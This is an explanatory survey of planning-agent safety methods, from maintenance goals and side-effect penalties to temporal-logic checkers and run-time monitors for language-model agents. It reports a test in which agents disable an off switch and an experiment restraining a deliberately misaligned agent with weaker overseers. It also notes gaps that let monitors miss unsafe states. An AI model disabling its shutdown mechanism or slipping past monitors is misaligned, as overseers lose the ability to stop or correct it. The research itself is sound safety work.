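Part of the difficulty is that something may still need protection after a plan ends. Researchers who build belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents deal with this through maintenance goals. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to, and it revises all of them as it works. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) explain in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* that such an agent drops an achievement goal once it has reached it, but keeps a maintenance goal even while the condition is true.

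Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, define two ways of pursuing a maintenance goal, following work by Duff, Harland and Thangarajah in 2006. Let C be the condition, B the agent's beliefs, and π some method of prediction:

- **Reactive:** when B ⊨ ¬C, the agent adopts a goal of restoring C.
- **Proactive:** when B ⊨ π(¬C), the agent adopts a goal of preventing the failure.

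In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare reactive and proactive maintenance on a simulated Mars rover. The rover has to visit places on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each move uses one unit of a 40-unit battery, and the only charger is at the centre. The reactive rover tries to keep its charge above 20, which is enough to reach the charger from any cell. The proactive rover tries to keep its charge above the number of moves it needs to reach the charger from its current cell.

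Suppose site A is 12 moves from the charger, and site B is 9 moves from A and 7 from the charger. After 20 moves the reactive rover is one cell short of B, but its charge has fallen to 20, so it returns to the charger, recharges and sets out again. Visiting both sites and returning takes it at least 40 moves. The proactive rover calculates that the round trip takes 28 moves and completes it on one charge.

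In experiments averaged over 100 runs, the proactive rovers used less power than the reactive ones, and every version reached all its sites. A new scheduler that simulates different orders of actions reduced power use further under both policies, partly because it found moves that served several goals at once.

These rovers could predict their battery levels perfectly because every move used exactly one unit of charge. When an agent can't predict violations reliably, Wu and colleagues recommend a reactive goal with a cautious threshold. The threshold matters because a rover with a flat battery can't drive to the charger. More generally, a reactive goal protects only what the agent can still repair after it notices the failure. Someone who wants a softbot to protect paper.tex this way should tell it to maintain two copies, because it can replace one lost copy from the other but can't recover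 the file once both are gone.

### Restoring the condition when events allow it

It is hard to say what can reasonably be required of an agent when outside events keep interrupting it. Suppose its job is to keep a customer-service inbox empty. "Always empty" is impossible, since messages will arrive. "Always eventually empty" is a weaker requirement, but even a diligent agent will fail to meet it if messages arrive faster than it can answer them. A lazy agent will fail too, so the requirement doesn't distinguish between them.

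*Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) proposed a weaker standard, and *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) develops it in full. The agent must restore the condition within *k* steps if no outside events interfere during that time. Computer scientists had studied a similar property of distributed systems, called self-stabilisation, since the 1970s.

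The definition separates the agent's actions from outside events. Let E be the set of states in which the condition holds. Let K be the agent's policy, which gives an action for some or all states, and let exo(*s*) be the set of outside events that can happen in state *s*. Let Reach be the set of all states that can arise, from any of the possible starting states, through any mixture of the policy's actions and outside events. Then K *k*-maintains the condition if, for every *s* in Reach:

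every run *s*, s₁, …, sₗ of K alone, with l ≤ *k*, contains a state in E

A run stops before *k* steps only if K gives no action for its last state. An interruption halfway through a repair leads to another state in Reach, and the same guarantee applies from there because *s* ranges over all of Reach.

Baral and colleagues illustrate this with two buffers, each with room for three objects. Outside events put objects into buffer 1. The agent can move an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2, or process an object in buffer 2, which removes it. The condition is that buffer 1 is empty. The agent's policy is to move an object whenever buffer 1 is not empty and buffer 2 has room, and otherwise to process one.

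If objects keep arriving, this agent can work for ever without emptying buffer 1:

(1, 2) → an object arrives → (2, 2) → move → (1, 3) → process → (1, 2)

When arrivals stop, it recovers. The worst state is (3, 3), with both buffers full:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | process | (3, 2) |
| 2 | move | (2, 3) |
| 3 | process | (2, 2) |
| 4 | move | (1, 3) |
| 5 | process | (1, 2) |
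| 6 | move | (0, 3) |

The policy therefore 6-maintains the condition. No policy could recover from (3, 3) faster, because three objects have to leave buffer 1 and the agent must first clear a space for each. Doing nothing does not maintain the condition for any *k*.

The definition also exposes risks that a classical planner would miss. Suppose Sam may erase the tape at any time, and only the softbot deletes files from the disk. A classical planner would accept a plan that backs up paper.tex to tape and then deletes it from the disk. But once the file is only on tape, Reach includes a state with no copy, and no number of quiet steps can restore the file from there. Any policy that maintains "paper.tex is on the disk or on tape" must therefore keep the copy on the disk.

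The definition is lenient because it requires only that each run include some state in E. An agent may therefore break the condition itself repeatedly, provided that it is never more than *k* steps from repairing it. Preventing this also requires a dont-disturb constraint on the agent's own actions.

### Finding such a policy

Searching forward for a policy is awkward, because an action that leads towards E may pass through a state from which an outside event leads somewhere hopeless. The planner would then have to go back and try another. Baral and Eiter (2004), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, avoid this by calculating, for every state, a lower bound on the number of steps the agent needs to reach E:

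1. Give each state in E the bound 0 and every other state the bound 1.
2. For each action in a state outside E, take the highest bound among the states it might lead to, and add one. Raise the state's own bound to the lowest figure that any of its actions offers.
3. If a state's bound exceeds *k*, or it offers the agent no action and lies outside E, mark it as hopeless. If an outside event can lead from some state to a hopeless one, mark that state as hopeless too, even if it is in E.
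4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If a starting state is hopeless, no suitable policy exists. Otherwise, in each remaining state outside E, the agent can use the action with the lowest bound. This policy gives no actions inside E, so the agent itself never breaks the condition. The bounds only rise and don't need to go beyond *k* + 1, so the calculation finishes in polynomial time.

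That is polynomial in the number of states, but a planner usually has a list of fluents rather than a list of states, and forty fluents give more than a trillion states. Baral and colleagues proved that deciding whether a policy exists is P-complete when the input lists every state and EXPTIME-complete when it describes states by fluents. The EXPTIME result holds even if *k* is 1, every action has a single outcome, and there is only one kind of outside event. This is a stronger hardness result than the one for classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete, because EXPTIME-complete problems are known to need exponential time and nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems do.

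*Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* (Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, 2017) studies how to verify that a given policy maintains its goal when the agent gets a respite from outside changes.

### What to compare the world with

Someone still has to specify the condition in a maintenance goal. A planner that protects unspecified things by counting changes needs a state to compare against, and there are several possible choices when the world is changing.

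*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers penalising an agent for how far the present state is from the initial one, but objects that such an agent would "resist any other source of change", including natural processes and the actions of other agents. The agent would be vigilant without having been designed to be, and would compress Sam's mail file for the same reason as the softbot with a restore constraint. The paper's alternative, as Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe it in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, is to compare the future under the agent's policy with the future under a policy of doing nothing.

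Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind examined the choice in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step, their agent receives the reward for its task minus a penalty:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here *s′* is the baseline state that the agent compares with the actual state *s*. The function *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

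The following example combines two of their test environments. A robot works beside two conveyor belts. One carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner, and the other carries a vase towards a drop, where it will break. The robot's task is to take the vase off its belt.

| Baseline | What it contains | What the penalty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | sushi uneaten, vase intact | saving the vase, but also taking the sushi away from the diner |
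| Inaction: the state if the robot had never acted | sushi eaten, vase broken | leaving the sushi alone, but putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction: the state if the robot had skipped only its latest action | whatever would have followed from the previous state | leaving the sushi alone, saving the vase and then stopping |

Krakovna and colleagues call taking the sushi "interference" and putting the vase back "offsetting". Offsetting happens because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot is penalized for differing from that baseline at every step until the vase breaks. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized once, when it lifts the vase. After that, skipping an action would leave the vase where it is, so there is no further penalty.

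In the tests, a score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour and 0 meant the unwanted behaviour. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Some penalties caused the harm they were meant to prevent. Two of the three distance measures lowered the sushi score to 0 when the baseline was the initial state, and discounted versions of two measures lowered the vase score to 0 under the inaction baseline. All the measures did well on both tests with the stepwise baseline.

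In a classical planning problem, the initial state and the inaction state are the same, so Pozanco and colleagues could measure disruption from the initial state without encouraging interference. Measuring it this way would risk encouraging interference if the planner's model included Sam.

The stepwise baseline has its own weaknesses. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what happens if the robot takes the action and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it skips the action too.

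A harder problem is deciding what "doing nothing" means. If an agent driving along a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty when compared with a crash, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is difficult to define such a default that works for every task.

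### Measuring the difference by what remains possible

The agent also needs a measure of distance from the baseline state. An obvious measure, whether the agent can still return to that state, treats every irreversible change alike. After breaking one vase, the agent already receives the maximum penalty, so it has no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead averages over everything the agent might have been able to reach:

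d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; *s*) − R(sₜ; *s*), 0), summed over all states *s* in S

R(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. In the undiscounted version, when each action has only one possible outcome, it is 1 if *y* is reachable from *x* and 0 if not. The penalty is then the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

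If we ignore everything else, a room with two vases has four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. Breaking the second vase therefore adds 1/4 to the penalty, less than the 2/4 for breaking the first.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with rewards. Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ in addition to its real task. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most that the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best. With a₀ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's new objective are:

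Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, a₀)|

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Scale(*s*) keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. An action incurs a large penalty if it greatly changes what the agent could achieve on many other tasks. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the work, reports that even randomly generated ones made agents both careful and effective.

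The formula penalises gains as well as losses. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. Disabling the switch gives the agent more options than it would otherwise have had, which a penalty on losses alone does not count. But an agent penalised for gains also becomes reluctant to make improvements that people would welcome.

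Nearly all this evidence comes from gridworlds, where agents move around a small board. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means about a million pairs even for the disk task's ten fluents. In their 2021 review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans found the early results promising for some types of side effect but concluded that important challenges remained.

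### Setting the level of caution from experience

One unsolved problem was how to choose λ. If it is too low, the agent does damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed adjusting it while the agent works. They also replaced the Q-values, which are hard to compute outside a gridworld, with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a simple safety rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The penalty keeps the earlier form:

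Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ |qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − qᵢ(*s*, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(*s*, *a*) − λₜ × Δ(*s*, *a*), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then learns whether the action did harm, recorded as a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and updates λ:

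λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α)

The user chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. Adding up the updates over T steps gives the average loss:

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (η × T)

If λ is bounded, the last term can't stay above zero as T grows, so the average loss ends up at or below α. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. Overman and Bayati show that λ is bounded because the agent always chooses the default once λ is high enough.

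The argument relies heavily on the default and on the overseers. For the car on the winding road, a default of doing nothing is the most dangerous choice available, and raising λ would increase the danger. If every overseer scores an action the same as the default, its penalty is zero, so no value of λ will deter the agent from taking it. The agent also has to find out about the harm, which may be impossible if the harm appears much later.

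Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair tasks. Weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tempt players to behave unethically, the method substantially reduced violations without lowering reward. In both cases the rate of violations came close to the chosen target.

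A target rate makes sense for harms that people can tolerate occasionally, such as an untidy change to a program. It is a poor substitute for a dont-disturb constraint on files with no other copy. With α at 0.05, an agent that takes a thousand actions could destroy fifty files and still meet the target.

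## Which should give way when safety, goals and tidiness conflict?

In Weld and Etzioni's strict order, dont-disturb constraints override the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore constraints. This order doesn't allow a planner to accept some harm in return for getting work done, as a user does by setting a target rate of harm. Weld and Etzioni put safety first, following Asimov, and tidiness last because they consider it only a "background desire".

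The order also ranks safety constraints above tidiness constraints. If the softbot could recompress the mail file only by deleting the last copy of paper.tex to make room, it would have to leave the mail file uncompressed.

Both steps look right in the disk task. A softbot that can free space only by destroying a thesis should refuse, and a user who asks for an uncompressed mail file should get one. But it is easy to construct cases where they look wrong. Suppose the tape-or-disk rule covers every file, including a week-old log of printer errors, and a hospital's patient records will stop updating unless the softbot frees some space. If the tape is full and the log is the only file the softbot could delete, it will refuse to delete the log.

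Ranking goals above tidiness can fail just as badly. A user asks a robot for a report on yellow paper, which lies at the bottom of a cabinet holding ten thousand sorted sheets. White paper would do almost as well, but the goal specifies yellow. The robot empties the cabinet, delivers the report, finds that it can't sort the sheets again and abandons that clean-up goal. The ranking depends only on whether a condition is classed as safety, a goal or tidiness, not on the size of the benefit or the mess.

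Sometimes the conflict comes from a gap in the planner's knowledge. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) describes self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles. The cars stopped when seagulls stood in the street and would not move. The developers kept the rule and added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds.

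An agent can also ask the user. The same survey describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes nothing the user might care about. If there is no such plan, it asks which features it may change. One question about the printer log would save the hospital's records if someone answered in time.

### When every action carries some risk

Real tapes sometimes fail. If every backup has a one-in-a-million chance of being unreadable, no plan that deletes paper.tex from the disk is certain to preserve it. An absolute constraint then forbids the deletion, however many backups the softbot makes. Disks fail too, so the constraint also forbids leaving the file where it is. It therefore rules out every plan and gives the planner no way to choose the least risky one.

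Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what kind of preference lies behind such a constraint. In standard utility theory, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. One axiom, continuity, covers someone who prefers A to B and B to C. It requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good to them as B. People who drive to a better shop seem to accept a gamble of this kind, with a tiny chance of a fatal crash. The "Safety First" axiom rules it out for one unsafe outcome *u*. For all safe prospects *p* and *q*, and every ε > 0:

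ε*u* + (1 − ε)*p* ≺ *q*

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". Any chance of *u*, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one, however good *p* is and however poor *q* is. No single number can represent these preferences, so the agent compares two numbers in order, first the probability of avoiding *u* and then the expected value of the task if *u* is avoided. This is a lexicographic order, like that of a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.

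Unlike an absolute constraint, which can rule out every plan, a lexicographic order always selects one. But it ranks the slightest reduction in risk above any gain in the other objectives. Because two plans seldom carry exactly the same risk, the value of the task will rarely affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such orders suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which "may be less common in practice".

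The two usual repairs are to limit the probability of a violation or to give a violation a cost. Let R be a plan's risk and C its cost in everything else:

- **Bound:** minimise C, subject to R ≤ δ.
- **Cost:** minimise C + λR.
- **Strict order:** minimise R, and use C only to break ties.

Suppose the disk itself never fails, a full disk costs the user 200 minutes of trouble, and losing paper.tex would cost about a week, or 10,000 minutes. These figures are invented:

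| Option | R | C, in minutes | C + 10,000R |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the disk full | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| back up once, then delete | 1% | 10 | 110 |
| back up, check the copy, then delete | 0.1% | 30 | 40 |
| make two checked copies, then delete | 0.01% | 60 | 61 |

Under the strict order, the planner leaves the disk full. With a 1% bound on risk, it chooses the single backup, and with a penalty of 10,000 minutes, it chooses the checked one. The checked backup takes twenty minutes longer and removes nine-tenths of the risk, but the bound gives no credit for reducing a risk that is already within it.

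When risk is a penalty added to the total, the planner takes more risk if safety takes longer. If a slow tape drive raised C to 150 minutes for one checked copy and 300 for two, the totals would be 160 and 301, and the planner would choose the single backup again. A 0.5% bound on risk would still require a checked copy.

A very high penalty can have the same effect as the strict order. In the table, any penalty above 1.4 million minutes makes the planner leave the disk full. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If it isn't, a new option with a slightly different risk could require a new penalty.

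A 1% limit on the risk of loss per task still allows a 63% chance of at least one loss over a hundred tasks. If the limit covers a whole plan instead, the right action can depend on how much risk the plan has already taken. Suppose a plan may risk 1% in total and includes two deletions, each with a risk of 0.6% if done quickly or 0.1% if done carefully. The softbot can do only one of them quickly. But if it replans after a quick first deletion and resets the limit to 1%, it will do the second quickly too, for a total risk of about 1.2%, which exceeds the original limit.

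The best policy under a bound may also choose actions at random. With a limit of 0.5% on the average risk, the softbot in the table does best by making a single backup 44% of the time and a checked one otherwise, which takes 21 minutes on average instead of 30. Few users would want it to decide at random whether to check a copy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic order avoids both problems, as ordinary utilities do. If later rewards count for less, as is usually assumed, one fixed policy is best from every starting state and needs no randomness.

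### Putting the task first

Even a small bound may be too strict when the side effect is a splash of water or a dirty rug. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) reverses the order of dont-disturb. Its agent optimises its task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a stated amount of the task's value, called the slack. In the paper's example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly, and the shortest route crosses a rug. The owner might accept a slightly slower delivery to keep the rug clean, but not one that takes ten times as long.

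Let V* be the best value the task can have and V(π) its value under policy π. With slack δ, the agent chooses the policy with the smallest penalty for side effects among those that satisfy:

V* − V(π) ≤ δ

The agent can calculate the slack it needs to avoid all side effects. It disables every action that causes one, solves the task again and takes the difference in value between the original solution and the new one. If the route over the rug takes 10 steps and the way round takes 12, the slack is 2. If there is no way round, no finite slack is enough, and the user has to choose how much slack to allow.

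The weight on disruption in the earlier compilations set an exchange rate between changes and cost. With slack, nobody has to convert time and damage into a common unit. But the agent will use all of its slack for even a small improvement. In one example from the paper, giving up 25% of the task's value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up 50% removes the penalty. An agent with 50% slack gives up the extra 25% whether or not avoiding 3 units of penalty is worth it. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that the order of priorities may have to change when side effects are critical to safety.

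The robot's model contains nothing about dirt on rugs, so the agent has to learn what people mind. The paper compares several ways of doing this:

| Source | What the agent learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | a person's exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | people can rarely give exact figures |
| Approval | a person's yes or no to randomly chosen actions | a strict judge hides how severe an effect is, and a lenient one hides mild effects |
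| Corrections | a person who stops the agent and supplies a better action | someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | differences between a person's route and its own | it learns nothing about places the person never visits |
| Exploration | penalties that it meets in a simulator | a designer has to put the penalties there |

A statistical model then extends the answers to situations the agent has not met. The tests used the box task and a driving task with puddles and pedestrians, each on five grids of 15 by 15 cells. A mild side effect carried a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalties after 500 answers. Corrections needed few examples, but more demonstrations did not always help. The slack needed to avoid every side effect was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. The agent learned less well when its model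 left out a relevant feature, such as whether the floor had a rug.

A person can also remove the conflict by changing the room. In another test, a simulated designer could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After watching at most five of the robot's runs, it found a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route.

### How to spend the slack

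Whether the method works at all can depend on how the agent spreads its slack over a plan. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method, which gives each step an allowance of (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total slack and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, each step may lose only 0.05. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, but that would lose 5, which is within the total slack but more than any single step is allowed.

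Their own method lets the agent use the whole slack at once. It also handles side effects that depend on history. A pedestrian may forgive one splash but not a car that speeds through every puddle, and a rug that is 5% dirty is better than one that is 50% dirty. A small automaton classifies each run's side effects as absent, mild or severe. An eight-node automaton trained on 75 examples classified about 91% of box runs correctly, and a seven-node automaton trained on 300 examples classified about 89% of driving runs correctly.

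The table shows the share of runs with a side effect at 25% slack. The older method had a perfect model of immediate side effects.

| Task and type of side effect | Task only | Slack divided among steps | Slack for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, immediate | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving, immediate | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box, depends on history | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Driving, depends on history | 100% | 99% | 0% |

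These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, where slack did reduce side effects. The 2022 paper gives the same formula with γ = 0.95. In its driving task, slowing down adds one unit of cost, which the formula allows only if the total slack is at least 20. The earlier experiments may have applied the slack differently.

Srivastava and colleagues also replace the order of priority with limits on how often each class of side effect may occur and how much task value may be lost. These limits can be incompatible. With 15% slack in task value and no side effects allowed, the planner found no solution to the box task.

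### Several agents, several orders

With several robots, each may behave well alone and still contribute to a problem, for instance when all of them carry large shelves through a corridor that people need. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* divides the joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. Let R be the joint penalty, R* the highest possible penalty, and mᵢ the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have brought about. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot *i*'s share of R is proportional to:

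bᵢ = ½ (R* + R − mᵢ)

If R* is 10, R is 6, and only one of two robots could have lowered the penalty, to 2, the values of *b* are 7 for that robot and 5 for the other. Their penalties are 3.5 and 2.5. Even the robot that could have changed nothing receives a substantial share, because R* appears in both values.

The share of harmful states fell from 40% to 10% in a test with two real robots, where the layout made some side effects unavoidable. In simulations with 25 robots, some side effects remained even when every robot revised its policy, because each still prioritized its own task.

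One fixed order may not suit every place. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order change with the context. In its example, a car puts pedestrian safety first in a busy city and travel time first on a highway, where there are normally no pedestrians. If someone does walk onto that highway, they are in a region where their safety ranks below travel time.

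Switching orders can also trap an agent, because the policy for one region may send it across a boundary and the policy for the next may send it back. Rustagi and colleagues look for states from which the agent can never reach the goal, then revise the policies of the less important contexts. In three simulated domains, this repair raised the agent's success rate from between 83% and 95% to 100%. When the agent had to infer the contexts from ten expert runs, its success rate in the taxi domain fell to 63%.

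### Using things up

Neither dont-disturb nor restore suits things that a task legitimately consumes. A dont-disturb constraint on eggs prevents the agent from making an omelette. A restore constraint produces a clean-up goal for every broken egg, but the agent can't mend eggs, so it abandons these goals and nothing discourages it from breaking every egg in the box.

Weld and Etzioni call their constraint on using up valuable resources min-consume. They give no formal definition, but the natural one is this. If use(π) is the amount of the resource that plan π consumes, π satisfies the constraint when:

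use(π) ≤ use(π′) for every plan π′ that reaches the goal

This makes planning an optimisation problem, because a recipe that uses three eggs doesn't reveal whether another recipe uses two.

A fixed limit, such as "use at most three eggs", is easier. The planner keeps a count and rejects any action that would exceed the limit. It can then try a limit of two, and then one, solving an ordinary planning problem each time. The hardest step is the last one, proving that no plan meets the next limit. The plan that uses the fewest eggs may also use the most butter, in which case the user has to say which matters more or set an exchange rate between them.

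### Constraints or utilities?

The best argument for constraints is that people can check them. A user can read the sentence "every file stays on the disk or on tape", a planner can test each action against it, and an auditor can later compare it with a log. Enforcing it takes little computation, and the planner can stop at the first plan that passes. Some mistakes also show up early. A softbot with too strict a constraint refuses a reasonable request before anything happens, whereas a user may not discover that the penalty for losing a file was set too low until the file is gone.

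A defender of utilities can reply that this clarity hides a judgement, because putting a condition under dont-disturb gives it unlimited weight. Few people would defend that for a printer log. Once tapes can fail, someone must also set a number for the acceptable risk, even for the clearest constraint. And a missing constraint is no easier to notice than a penalty that is too low.

Utilities can express how much each thing matters, so a planner can use them to weigh the log against the patient records and the yellow paper against the sorted cabinet. They also handle risk without a separate rule. The objection is that someone has to supply the numbers, and an optimiser will apply them in situations that person never considered. If paper.tex has a value of 10,000 minutes, the planner will destroy the only copy to save 200 colleagues an hour each, since that comes to 12,000 minutes. Some people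 will agree with that choice, but whoever wrote the paper probably won't, and would rather have had a constraint.

Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle trade-offs without "expensive decision theoretic techniques". Handling them still takes a lot of computation, as Pozanco and colleagues found when they added an exact penalty for disruption. That favours using penalties only for things people would trade, such as minutes, eggs and compressed files, and using a constraint with a stated limit on risk for the few files that have no other copy.

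## How are planners built on language models held to such conditions?

A classical planner can enforce a constraint on paper.tex because someone has told it what each action adds and deletes. A planner built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually has no such lists. It receives a request, a description or picture of its surroundings and the names of some tools, and it writes the next action as text. Given the disk task, it might write "rm paper.tex", the Unix command that deletes the file. If asked, the model would probably predict correctly that the file will be gone. But without a list of the command's effects, a safety test has nothing to compare with the tape-or-disk rule, and regression cannot work backwards through the command.

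A check therefore needs facts from outside the language model. It can use a separate model of the world to predict a proposed action's effects, or read the real state while the agent works. Reading the plan alone is rarely enough. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, points out that many risks depend on where objects and people are, which the text of a plan may not mention.

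*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) warns that an agent able to run code can overwrite family photos or work assignments, which is a new form of the old disk problem. Weld co-wrote it thirty years after the First Law paper. It argues that users should be able to correct misunderstandings before the agent does anything irrevocable.

### From English rules to an automaton

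Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, placed a checker between the language model and the robot it controls. The checker uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "in every state from now on", F means "now or in some later state", and φ W ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or for ever if ψ never does. Three of their rules look like this:

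| Rule in English | Formula |
|---|---|
| never put the book in the mailbox | G ¬in(book, mailbox) |
| turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book | ¬holding(book) W on(coffee machine) |
| go to the television if you have put the book on the bookshelf | G (on(book, bookshelf) → F at(television)) |

The mailbox rule is an avoid condition, and the coffee-machine rule works much like "sometime-before" in PDDL3. The system enforces them as follows:

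1. A language model translates each English rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary of fluents.
2. An expert checks the formulas, which is easier than writing them.
3. The system joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
4. The language model proposes one action, and the checker works out which fluents would change and moves the automaton accordingly.
5. If the automaton could then never reach an accepting location, meaning one where every rule is satisfied, the checker blocks the action. A language model explains the violation, and the explanation goes into the prompt for the next attempt.
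6. If the proposal is to stop, the automaton must already be in an accepting location.

In one test, the robot had to deliver a book under ten rules. The model proposed picking up the book, and the checker blocked this because the coffee machine was off. In the model's next plan, the robot turned the machine on first. Once the book was on the shelf, the model tried to stop, but the checker blocked this too because the robot still had to visit the television and put the mail on the office table.

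Yang and colleagues ran 20 household tasks in a simulator with GPT-4, now an older model. Given rules about moving and handling objects, the agent obeyed all of them in 30% of runs when the prompt left them out, and in 62% when the prompt included a version reworded by experts. With the checker, this rose to 94% using unverified translations of the rules and 100% using verified ones.

The 100% result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the simulator supplied the truth value of every fluent and the method assumes perfect predictions of what each action does. The agent still completed 98% of its tasks, which is more informative. With unchecked translations it completed 88%, so a mistranslated rule can block useful work as well as allow harm.

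The automaton also contains only the rules, not a map of the house. Suppose the robot's only route to the television closes once it has shelved the book. The checker will still permit the shelving, because the automaton has a path to an accepting location even though the robot can no longer reach the television. Pruning has the same weakness when it lets a planner fill the last space on a tape with the wrong file.

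### Checking whole plans and whole histories

Temporal logic has since become the dominant language for stating rules for such agents, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). The survey also describes a mismatch between standard temporal logic, which gives a yes-or-no verdict, and language models, whose safety is a matter of probability because they may act differently each time they run. This is a serious problem for proving in advance how an agent will behave. It matters less when a checker examines each action before the agent performs it, because the agent has already chosen the action.

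*CaMeLoT* (2026) extracts the properties a task should have from the user's prompt, writes them in temporal logic and verifies that the plan satisfies them. *VIGIL* (2026) instead monitors a software agent as it runs. It records the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other programs, and tests each new call against rules about the whole record. A rule might allow an action only after a safeguard, or require the agent to meet some obligation before it releases a file. Because the record is finite, the monitor can expand a rule into a logical formula with no operators for time. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks each call with one query.

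However, a monitor that checks only the record of an agent's calls can miss an unsafe state. Like a "sometime-before" constraint, the rule "delete a file only after backing it up" doesn't stop an agent from erasing the backup before it deletes the file. To protect paper.tex, the rule must also cover erasing the backup, or the monitor must check that the backup is still on the tape.

All these systems need someone to supply the rules. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps a store of constraints separate from the planner, and a trained model selects the ones that apply to the current task and scene. An inspector then examines the plan, sends any missing constraints back for replanning and adds new ones to the store. Users don't have to list every constraint for each task, but the planner won't receive a rule that both the learned selector and the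 learned inspector overlook.

### Rules that act at run time

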